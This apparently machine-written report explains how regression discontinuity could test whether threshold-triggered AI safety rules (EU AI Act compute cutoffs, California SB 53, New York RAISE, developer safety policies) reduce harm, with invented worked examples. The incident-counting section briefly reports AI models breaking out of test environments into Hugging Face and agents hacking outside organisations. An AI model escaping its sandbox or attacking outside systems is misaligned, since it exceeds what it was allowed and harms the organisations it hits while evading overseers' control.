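# Threshold-triggered AI safety commitments as natural experiments

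## What threshold-triggered commitments are, and how a rule can serve as an experiment

A threshold-triggered commitment is a promise or legal duty to take a stated safety measure once some quantity passes a stated number or a date arrives. Governments and AI developers have adopted many of these since 2023. They are a type of if-then commitment, the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses for agreements, frameworks or regulations that attach actions to predefined conditions. A promise to add safeguards "if the model looks dangerous" is also an if-then commitment, but researchers can't use it as something like an experiment because it contains neither a number nor a date.

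The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips running for a week to reach the EU's threshold.

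A tripwire is an evaluation result that a developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this approach in the 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model's capabilities passed one of the policy's "Capability Thresholds", Anthropic could deploy it only with stricter protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

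Scheduled dates are simpler. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) dates the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models to August 2025. A year later, on 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers that break those duties.

It is largely unknown whether measures like these reduce harm. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harms as "often uncertain" and varying across time and applications.

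### Why a plain comparison misleads

Comparing models that have a safeguard with models that lack it can be misleading, because safeguards go to the most capable models, which are also the most likely to cause harm. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a regulatory trigger because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which more people use and rely on, and which do more damage when someone misuses them. A compute trigger therefore makes it hard to separate the effect of a safeguard from the greater risk of the models it applies to.

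Economists and statisticians describe the problem with two potential outcomes for each model. Y(1) is the harm that would follow if the model had the safeguard, and Y(0) is the harm that would follow if it did not. The effect of the safeguard on that model is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same model, but the table below can list both because its numbers are invented. In this example, a rule requires a safeguard on every model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, every developer complies, and the outcome is the number of serious misuse incidents per million users in the first year.

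| Model | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Y(0): incidents without safeguard | Y(1): incidents with safeguard | What a researcher observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 0.4 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| C | 0.8 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| D | 1.25 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 3 | 25 | 19 | 19 |
| F | 8 | 29 | 23 | 23 |

The safeguard prevents six incidents per million users on every model. But a researcher who averages the last column finds 19 incidents for the three models with the safeguard and 15 for the three without, and might conclude that it makes things worse by four. The arithmetic behind the mistake is general:

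observed difference = average effect on the safeguarded models + [average Y(0) of the safeguarded models − average Y(0) of the others]

With the numbers in the table, +4 = −6 + (25 − 15). The term in brackets is the confounding by capability. Even without any safeguards, models D, E and F would have averaged ten more incidents than models A, B and C.

A researcher could try to adjust for capability, say by comparing models with similar benchmark scores. This accounts for whatever the scores measure, but not for unrecorded differences, such as how attractive a model is to criminals or how carefully its developer screens customers.

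### Comparing cases just either side of the line

In a natural experiment, a rule or event, rather than the researcher, assigns a measure in a way that permits a fair comparison. Regression discontinuity (RD) is a method for finding natural experiments in threshold rules. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study whether merit awards improved students' later academic careers. The awards went to students whose test score reached a fixed mark. Award winners were stronger on average than other students, but students who had just missed the mark were a good comparison group for students who had just reached it.

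In the vocabulary that has since become standard, the test score is the running variable, the number that decides whether the rule applies. The mark is the cutoff and the award is the treatment. For an AI threshold the running variable might be training compute, the cutoff 10²⁵ FLOP, and the treatment whatever safety measure or bundle of measures the rule requires. Lee and Lemieux (2009), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, write the effect as the difference between two limits. With Y for the outcome, X for the running variable and c for the cutoff,

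effect at the cutoff = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average outcome as the running variable approaches the cutoff from above, where cases have the treatment. The second is the average outcome as the variable approaches the cutoff from below.

In the invented table, models C and D are the nearest to the line. Comparing just those two gives 15 − 19 = −4, which has the right sign but is off by two because D is somewhat bigger than C. An RD analysis corrects for this difference by fitting a line or curve to the cases on each side of the cutoff and comparing the two at the cutoff. The numbers here follow curves that pass through 20 incidents without the safeguard and 14 with it at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap is −6, the true effect. Lee and Lemieux point out that some extrapolation of this kind is unavoidable, because narrowing the window around the cutoff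 eventually leaves no cases in it.

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) describes a medical example, a study by Goulden and colleagues of whether the contrast dye used in a lung scan damages the kidneys. Guidance at the time recommended the scan for emergency patients whose D-dimer level, a blood measurement used when doctors suspect a clot in the lung, was above a set value. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and patients below it about 50, so a plain comparison of their kidneys would partly have reflected the difference in age. Close to the cutoff, the age gap was much smaller and the other characteristics the researchers measured were similar. Among patients in this range, they found no evidence of lasting harm from the scan.

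All of this depends on the continuity assumption. Average Y(0) and average Y(1) must each change smoothly as the running variable passes the cutoff, so that the average outcome would not have jumped there without the treatment. Cases far from the cutoff may differ greatly, and harm may rise steeply with compute, as long as nothing other than the treatment changes abruptly at the cutoff.

Two things would invalidate the experiment, and one is another change at the same threshold. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents, then a jump in recorded incidents could come from any of them. The reporting duty might raise the count while the others lower it. Dates have the same weakness. For example, the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission's power to fine model providers began.

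The other problem is precise control of the running variable. Lee and Lemieux imagine an exam with a pass mark of 50 per cent on which half the questions are trivial. Able students who know that a scholarship depends on passing check their easy answers and make sure they get 50 per cent. The students who narrowly fail are then all less able, so a researcher can learn nothing from them about those who narrowly passed. If the questions are hard instead, students can raise their expected score through effort but cannot fix it exactly, so luck largely determines which side of the mark a borderline student lands on. Lee and Lemieux show that treatment near the cutoff is then as good as randomly assigned, even though students have some influence over their scores.

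Developers seem able to choose which side of a training-compute threshold they land on, which is a problem for a natural experiment. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, since regulators can then act early. But the same estimate lets a developer who wants to avoid the EU's duties plan a run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold. Scores on a difficult capability evaluation are probably harder to control so exactly, although the developer often designs and runs the evaluation.

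The discussion so far has assumed that every developer obeys the rule, which makes the design "sharp". In practice, some developers below a cutoff will adopt the safeguard anyway, and some above it will be late. In a fuzzy RD, crossing the cutoff changes the probability of treatment by less than 100 percentage points. The researcher then divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of treatment. Suppose the share of models with the safeguard rises from 30 per cent just below the cutoff to 80 per cent just above it, and incidents fall by three per million users. The estimated effect of the safeguard is −3 / 0.5 = −6, or six fewer incidents per million users. This estimate applies only to models near the cutoff whose treatment the rule changed, and it needs further assumptions, chiefly that crossing the cutoff affects incidents only through the safeguard.

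Fuzzy RD works like an instrumental variable (IV) design, in which a researcher estimates the effect of a treatment using a variable, the instrument, that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) adds the condition that the instrument must be unrelated to how the cases would have fared with or without the treatment.

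### Reasons for hope and for doubt

In principle, AI safety rules suit these methods fairly well. An RD study needs a known cutoff, a recorded score and an outcome. Many policy areas lack a known cutoff because officials decide case by case, but AI thresholds are explicit and numerical, and laws have set dates. Training compute is easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler note that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify it. There is also more than one rule to study. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe what developers will do about severe risks.

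The first doubt is whether there will be enough models near the threshold to measure the rule's effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. By April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Even 306 models would be a small sample, and only those near the threshold would be very informative. Goulden and colleagues had 156,028 patients, and their 95 per cent interval for the effect of the scan still ran from a loss of 4.9 units of kidney function to a gain of 4.0.

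Leading developers also pass a fixed cutoff quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer goes from half the cutoff to twice the cutoff in twelve months, perhaps training only one or two models in between. Smaller developers continue to reach the cutoff afterwards, which adds models to the sample, but a study would then mostly be about those developers.

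Having few developers makes this worse. Models from one developer share staff, code and training data, so six of them give a study less evidence than six models from six developers.

Unlike students, who do not set the pass mark, developers write their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. Its main sections now cover a safety roadmap and risk reports, with the ASL safeguard levels left to an appendix. Some changes are not disclosed, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure these in developers' safety frameworks. A written rule also may not bind the developer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) objects that OpenAI's policy allows the chief executive to override safety recommendations. In that case, crossing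 a threshold might change nothing, leaving no effect to estimate.

Some people want developers to keep sharp thresholds for other reasons. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that abandoning "binary thresholds" could let risk escalate gradually without anyone reacting. Abandoning them would also remove the cutoff that an RD study depends on.

Developers can anticipate legal rules even though they do not write them. Bertuzzi traces the EU's compute threshold to 2023, so anyone planning a training run in 2026 had known the number for years. Legal deadlines can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems were due to start, and postponed those duties to December 2027. A company that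 expected the delay had little reason to prepare for the original date.

Even a clean estimate at the cutoff could miss part of what a rule does. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) argues that a threshold can be valuable as an incentive even where the conventional RD effect is zero, because people change their behaviour in response to the threshold itself. A developer might remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model to keep it below a tripwire. Comparing models just above and just below the tripwire would not capture that gain in safety.

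The shortage of cases near the threshold seems the hardest of these doubts to resolve. Researchers can look for signs of strategic behaviour and read old versions of a policy, but they have no way to make up for models that were never trained.

### Has anyone done it?

Eleven searches of the preprint server arXiv and the open web on 6 December 2026 found no published estimate of a safety measure's effect that relied on an AI threshold. An earlier search also found none. Such searches would not find unpublished work inside companies or governments, and they could miss a paper available only on a journal's own site.

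The closest thing is a November 2026 study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. They collected more than four million repository cards (the description pages of models, datasets and applications), a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and searched these for explicit mentions of the AI Act. They ended the collection on 2 September 2026, a month after the fines became possible, to give developers time to react. Mentions were rare, and the compliance statements among them were mostly about who is responsible and seldom about how anyone complies. The researchers describe what they found and make no claim about effects. Because the changes are dated, someone could use the same data to compare activity before and after 2 August, but the outcome would be mentions of the law, which are not a close measure of safety.

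Two neighbouring literatures estimate the causal effects of AI systems themselves, rather than of the safeguards around them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, to see how the system changes what people can do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) deals with how automated decision systems affect the defendants, patients and students they assess.

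## Listing the rules and choosing what to measure

The first such study will need a rule with enough cases near its cutoff and an outcome recorded the same way on both sides. The table lists the main rules in force or pending in December 2026, plus a revoked US order whose cutoff California and New York later reused. In the last column, "sharp" means that a rule's duties cover every case above the cutoff and none below it. The column describes only formal status, not what developers do in practice.

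| Rule | Unit | Running variable and cutoff | What switches on | Exceptions | Who can see the number | Sharp or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | Model | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers can rebut the presumption; the Commission can designate smaller models | Provider and Commission | Fuzzy |
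| EU guidelines, general-purpose models (in force, not binding) | Model | Training compute above 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Narrow models above the line, general ones below it; partial exemption for open-source models | Provider; the EU's AI Office on request | Fuzzy |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers (in force) | Developer, with some duties per model | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Short transparency report, incident reports, ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | An equivalent federal rule can replace the incident duties | Developer | Sharp |
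| California SB 53, large frontier developers (in force) | Developer | As above, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also a published safety framework and risk assessments | As above | Developer; revenue is often public | Sharp |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer, with some duties per model | The same two cutoffs as California | Similar to California | Models with no connection to New York | Developer | Sharp |
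| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Model | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Lower cutoff of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer and government | Sharp |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Model or company | Judgement about capabilities | Safeguards or analysis, depending on the threshold | Anthropic can revise its plans | Anthropic; the public sees redacted reports | No fixed cutoff |
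| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Model | "High" or "Critical" capability, judged from evaluations | Safeguards before release and, at "Critical", during development | Leadership can override its safety advisers | OpenAI; the public sees selected results | No fixed cutoff |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Model | "Critical Capability Levels", with alert thresholds on internal tests | Security and deployment measures | Google DeepMind chooses the measures case by case | Google DeepMind; the public sees selected results | No public cutoff |

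OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their policies often, so a researcher should check for versions later than the ones in the table.

### Compute cutoffs in law

The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so more models come near it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (from its online edition of the AI Act, as amended to July 2026), a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk.

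The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute. Because compute is one of the criteria, designation is presumably more likely just below 10²⁵ than far below it, and just below is where a researcher wants untreated cases. The Commission may not have designated many such models so far. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given lower priority to its rules on the designation criteria.

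According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that contests its model's systemic-risk status is released from the duties only once the Commission tells it that its argument has succeeded, so the model counts as treated until then. If the argument fails, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The researcher should record these dates, because a single yes-or-no column for "systemic risk" would omit them.

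The lower EU figure, 10²³ FLOP, is a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. The Commission chose it because training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. A model above the threshold can fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and some models below it can still qualify. There are many more models around 10²³ than around 10²⁵, but the duties that start at 10²³ concern documentation and copyright, so researchers would learn little about severe risks from studying this threshold.

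For companies that modify someone else's model, the running variable is the compute used for the modification as a share of the original model's training compute. They become providers themselves if that share exceeds a third. If the original was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁴ (15 per cent) would not make the modifier a provider, but fine-tuning with 8 × 10²⁴ (40 per cent) would. Many modifiers cannot find out the original figure. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, if the original model has systemic risk, these modifiers instead compare their own compute with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

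California's law is simpler. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It has no procedure for rebutting that classification or for designating smaller models. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a base model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. Because a model can cross the threshold after its initial training, a study would have to treat each version as a separate case.

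California requires developers to publish a report before releasing a frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other items, but it need not include training compute. Outsiders would have to estimate compute, and an error of 30 per cent is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Researchers would have somewhat better information in the EU. Providers must send the Commission information showing that they have met the condition, and the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models. The list would show each model's legal status, but not necessarily its compute.

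New York's RAISE Act has changed so much that most descriptions from 2025 are out of date. The amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeals and replaces the original article. The new definition of a frontier model uses California's figure of 10²⁶ operations and covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Large developers are now those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original test was based on compute. The state's financial regulator will have broad powers to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements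 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may yet collect figures that California does not.

All of these cutoffs can change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A multiyear study should record the cutoff that applied on each model's release date.

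### Company policies

Capability thresholds are much harder to use. Anthropic's current policy has four, and the lowest covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for these models. The protections include automatic filters on dangerous requests, access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. The policy extends the same protections to more kinds of use if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons.

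The other two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. If a model could plausibly carry out high-stakes sabotage, the main requirement is to describe its capabilities, its behaviour and how it is monitored in a published Risk Report. Automated research triggers more requirements, including central logs of all critical development work and review of the Risk Reports by an outside expert.

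None of these thresholds is defined by a fixed test score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The research threshold does contain numbers. It can be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. Progress is multiplicative here, so if compute and algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, a doubled rate gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But the pace of progress has only one value at a time, so a researcher has no other cases just below the threshold to compare it with.

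Earlier versions of the policy came closer to what an RD study needs. Version 2.0, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. In principle, a researcher could have compared models at 3.9 and 4.1 times the previous level, but only within one company and only to estimate the effect of the assessment itself. Version 2.0 also dropped tests fixed in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. This was reasonable for a safety team, but it left no score to use as a running variable.

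Crossing a threshold also changes less than it used to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy implied a pause in development or deployment if the required safeguards were not ready. The new policy drops this and turns the more demanding security standards into industry-wide recommendations. Since Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections, another model that crosses the lowest weapons threshold gets safeguards the company already has in place.

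The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It describes most levels in words, and a group of internal safety advisers reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind uses "early warning" tests with alert thresholds set to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level. An alert threshold could serve as a cutoff if the company published it along with the scores of models that did not reach it.

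California's SB 53 requires large developers to define capability thresholds in a published framework and comply with it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which should give researchers a dated history of each company's rules. The framework that the law covers may not be a company's best-known one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations.

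### Sharp on paper, fuzzy in practice

Suppose the Commission has designated 5 per cent of the models just below the EU's systemic-risk line of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10 per cent of providers just above it have rebutted the presumption of systemic risk. Crossing the line would then raise the probability of systemic-risk status by 85 percentage points, from 5 to 90 per cent. The design would be fuzzy, because the line doesn't fully determine status, but still strong.

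Developers can adopt a safeguard without a legal duty to do so, so legal status alone doesn't show how much a law changes their behaviour. The California legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If 80 per cent of models just below 10²⁶ operations come from developers with a published framework, the law can raise that share by at most 20 percentage points, however precise its definition. The law probably has a larger effect on incident reports, which fewer companies would file without being required to.

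Penalties also affect how far practice follows the law. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the EU's maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Morrison Foerster report that New York cut its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Other things equal, I expect behaviour to change more at the EU's threshold.

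### One cutoff, several duties

Even a perfectly sharp cutoff measures a package. Besides bringing several duties at once, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP may attract more attention from the regulator. In August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The jump at the cutoff is then

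jump = effect of evaluation + effect of mitigation + effect of reporting + effect of security + effect of extra scrutiny + any effects of the combination

A researcher who has only the left-hand side cannot work out the terms on the right.

This is called a compound treatment, and Eggers, Freier, Grembi and Nannicini (2018) describe it in *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds*. In France, Germany and Italy, national or regional laws tie features of local government, such as the mayor's salary, the number of councillors and the voting system, to a municipality's population. Several of these features often change at the same threshold. For many years a French town of 3,500 people had both a different voting system and a larger council than a town of 3,499, so a jump in turnout at that point could have come from either. Eggers et al. urge researchers to find out everything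 else that changes at a threshold before attributing a jump to one policy. They also defend the method, which may still be the best available for some policies.

The duties that AI rules add at a given threshold can differ between models. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic-risk status. When an open-source model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider takes on the systemic-risk duties and loses the exemption. The provider of a closed model already had the documentation duties, so it takes on only the systemic-risk duties. Pooling open-source and closed models would therefore average the effects of two different treatments.

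The laws also overlap. Most models that reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will already have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, if their developers sell them in Europe. A jump at 10²⁶ would therefore show what California's rules add to the EU's, which may be much less than their effect alone. From January 2027, New York's duties also begin at 10²⁶. New York copied California's definitions, which makes compliance simpler but removes a chance to study the two laws separately.

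California's two tiers make it possible to partly separate the effects of the duties in the package. Above 10²⁶ operations, every developer must publish a short report and disclose critical incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million also need a safety framework. Suppose that crossing the compute line lowers the rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points among smaller developers and by 5 points among larger ones. The extra duties would account for the 3-point difference if the shared duties worked equally well in both groups, which is doubtful because large companies have bigger safety teams. Comparing developers with revenue just below and just above $500 million would be more direct, but probably very few of them have a model above 10²⁶ operations.

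For some purposes, it is right to measure the package as a whole. A legislature deciding whether to keep SB 53 needs to know what the whole law does. A developer deciding whether to pay for better security needs to know the effect of that measure alone, which a single jump at the threshold doesn't show.

### Choosing outcomes

Catastrophic harm is the most important outcome to measure, but also the hardest to use. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose that each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident in a year, and that a safeguard halves that chance. With 100 models on each side of a cutoff, a researcher would expect 0.1 incidents a year without the safeguard and 0.05 with it, and would most likely see none. To have an 80 per cent chance of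 detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the study would need about 47,000 models on each side, each observed for a year.

A study therefore needs outcomes that occur often and plausibly lead to fewer catastrophes. Resistance to misuse seems the best of these. To measure it, an independent tester sends every model near the cutoff the same dangerous requests, including attempts to get round safeguards, and records the share that produce harmful help. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 20 per cent, the standard error for one model is about 1.3 percentage points. More requests would reduce this error but would not make up for a shortage of models.

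Models above and below the threshold must take the same tests. The evaluations that the AI Act requires are unsuitable because providers below the threshold need not run them. The tester should also hold constant the amount of computation each model can use to answer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main compute thresholds don't count this computation, even though a model can gain capability from longer reasoning or repeated attempts. If one model gets ten attempts at a dangerous task and another gets one, the comparison partly measures the number of attempts.

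Disclosure is the easiest outcome to collect. SB 53 requires seven items in every frontier developer's transparency report and four more from large developers, so a researcher could score each model's documentation from 0 to 11. But a jump in the score would show only that developers comply with the law, not whether anyone is safer as a result. Scoring information that the law does not require would be more interesting, because it would show whether developers become more open in general or do only the minimum.

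Security practice is closer to actual risk, since thieves who steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can run it without the developer's safeguards. But outsiders can't see most of it, and SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity. Companies also tend to secure their systems as a whole. If a developer improves its network security because one model crossed the threshold, its smaller models get the same protection. Comparing models just above and below the cutoff would then show no difference, even though the rule had improved security.

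Release delay is useful because dates are hard to dispute. The natural measure is the time from the end of training to release, but developers seldom publish when training ended. For the EU's rules, a researcher could count the days between a model's first release anywhere and its release in the EU. Some models may never reach Europe, though, and would have no delay to record. Delays are also harder to interpret than to measure, because developers might spend an extra month fixing dangerous behaviour or filling in forms. Delay is better treated as a burden the rule imposes, and reported alongside a measure of safety.

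With this many candidate outcomes, a researcher can easily find an apparent effect by chance. If a rule has no effect and a researcher tests five independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The researcher can avoid this by naming one main outcome before collecting the data.

### Why recorded incidents can rise when safety improves

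Incident counts look like the obvious measure of harm, but a rule that requires developers to report incidents changes the count directly. What a researcher sees is

recorded incidents = true incidents × share recorded

Suppose that a rule both improves safety and requires reports. The invented figures below are yearly totals for two otherwise similar groups of models.

| | True incidents, no rule | True incidents, rule | Share recorded, no rule | Share recorded, rule | Recorded, no rule | Recorded, rule |
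|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 40 | 30 | 25% | 60% | 10 | 18 |
| Severe | 10 | 7 | 90% | 100% | 9 | 7 |
| All | 50 | 37 | 38% | 68% | 19 | 25 |

The true number of incidents falls by 26 per cent, but the recorded number rises by 32 per cent. Because the share of minor incidents recorded has risen from 25 to 60 per cent, their true number would have to fall by more than 58 per cent before the recorded number fell. Counting only severe incidents gives the right answer in this example, because victims, journalists or the police would usually notice them anyway, so the rule adds little to the share recorded.

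Recent events suggest that the share recorded is well below 100 per cent and depends heavily on companies' choices. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. How lawyers settle that question will determine whether a whole class of events enters the official count.

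Reporting channels also change the share. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, as Mätzler describes. The Commission has also published a standard form for serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The form should make reports about models above the threshold easier to compare with each other, but it doesn't cover models below it.

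California's data will be even harder to use. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving frontier models within 15 days of discovering them, but the law only encourages reports about smaller models. The definition of an incident is also narrow, with theft of a model's weights counting only if it leads to death or injury, so there may be very few cases in most years. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. Nobody outside the government will know which model each report concerns, so they won't be able to tell whether it was above or below a cutoff.

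One remedy is to use a source that treats both sides alike, such as the records of security firms or of the platforms that suffer the attacks. Another comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two lists of incidents,

estimated true incidents = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both lists

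Developers report 18 of the minor incidents in the table under the rule. If an outside database has 10, of which 6 are also in the developers' reports, the estimated total is 18 × 10 / 6 = 30. Without the rule, developers disclose 10. If the database then has 12 and 3 appear in both, the estimate is 10 × 12 / 3 = 40. The method recovers the fall in incidents from 40 to 30, even though the number developers report rises from 10 to 18.

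This method works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Press coverage of an incident may push a developer to report it, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. If this happens more often on one side of the cutoff, the comparison is biased again. With real data, a researcher should therefore put more trust in severe incidents that outsiders discovered, even though there will be fewer of them.

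## Estimating an effect at a compute threshold

Once a researcher has chosen an outcome, estimating the jump takes a few steps. In this invented example, the outcome is resistance to misuse, and the threshold is the EU's systemic-risk line of 10²⁵ FLOP. A tester has measured the share of dangerous requests that each of ten models answers harmfully, and the design is sharp.

| Training compute (FLOP) | x = log₁₀(compute) − 25 | Treated | Harmful answers (%) |
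|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁴ | −1.0 | No | 21 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ | −0.8 | No | 21 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | −0.6 | No | 25 |
| 4.0 × 10²⁴ | −0.4 | No | 25 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | −0.2 | No | 28 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 | Yes | 25 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 | Yes | 29 |
| 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 | Yes | 29 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Yes | 32 |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 | Yes | 35 |

The treated models give harmful answers 30 per cent of the time on average, against 24 per cent for the untreated ones, so simply comparing the two averages would again give an estimated effect with the wrong sign.

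### Fitting a line on each side

The researcher starts by taking the base-10 logarithm of compute, which turns equal ratios into equal distances and keeps every model on the same side of the cutoff. Models at 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half and double the cutoff, are then both 0.30 from it. Without the logarithm, a single run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 49 times as far from the cutoff as the model at 2 × 10²⁵ and could determine the slope of the whole line. With the logarithm, it is less than six times as far.

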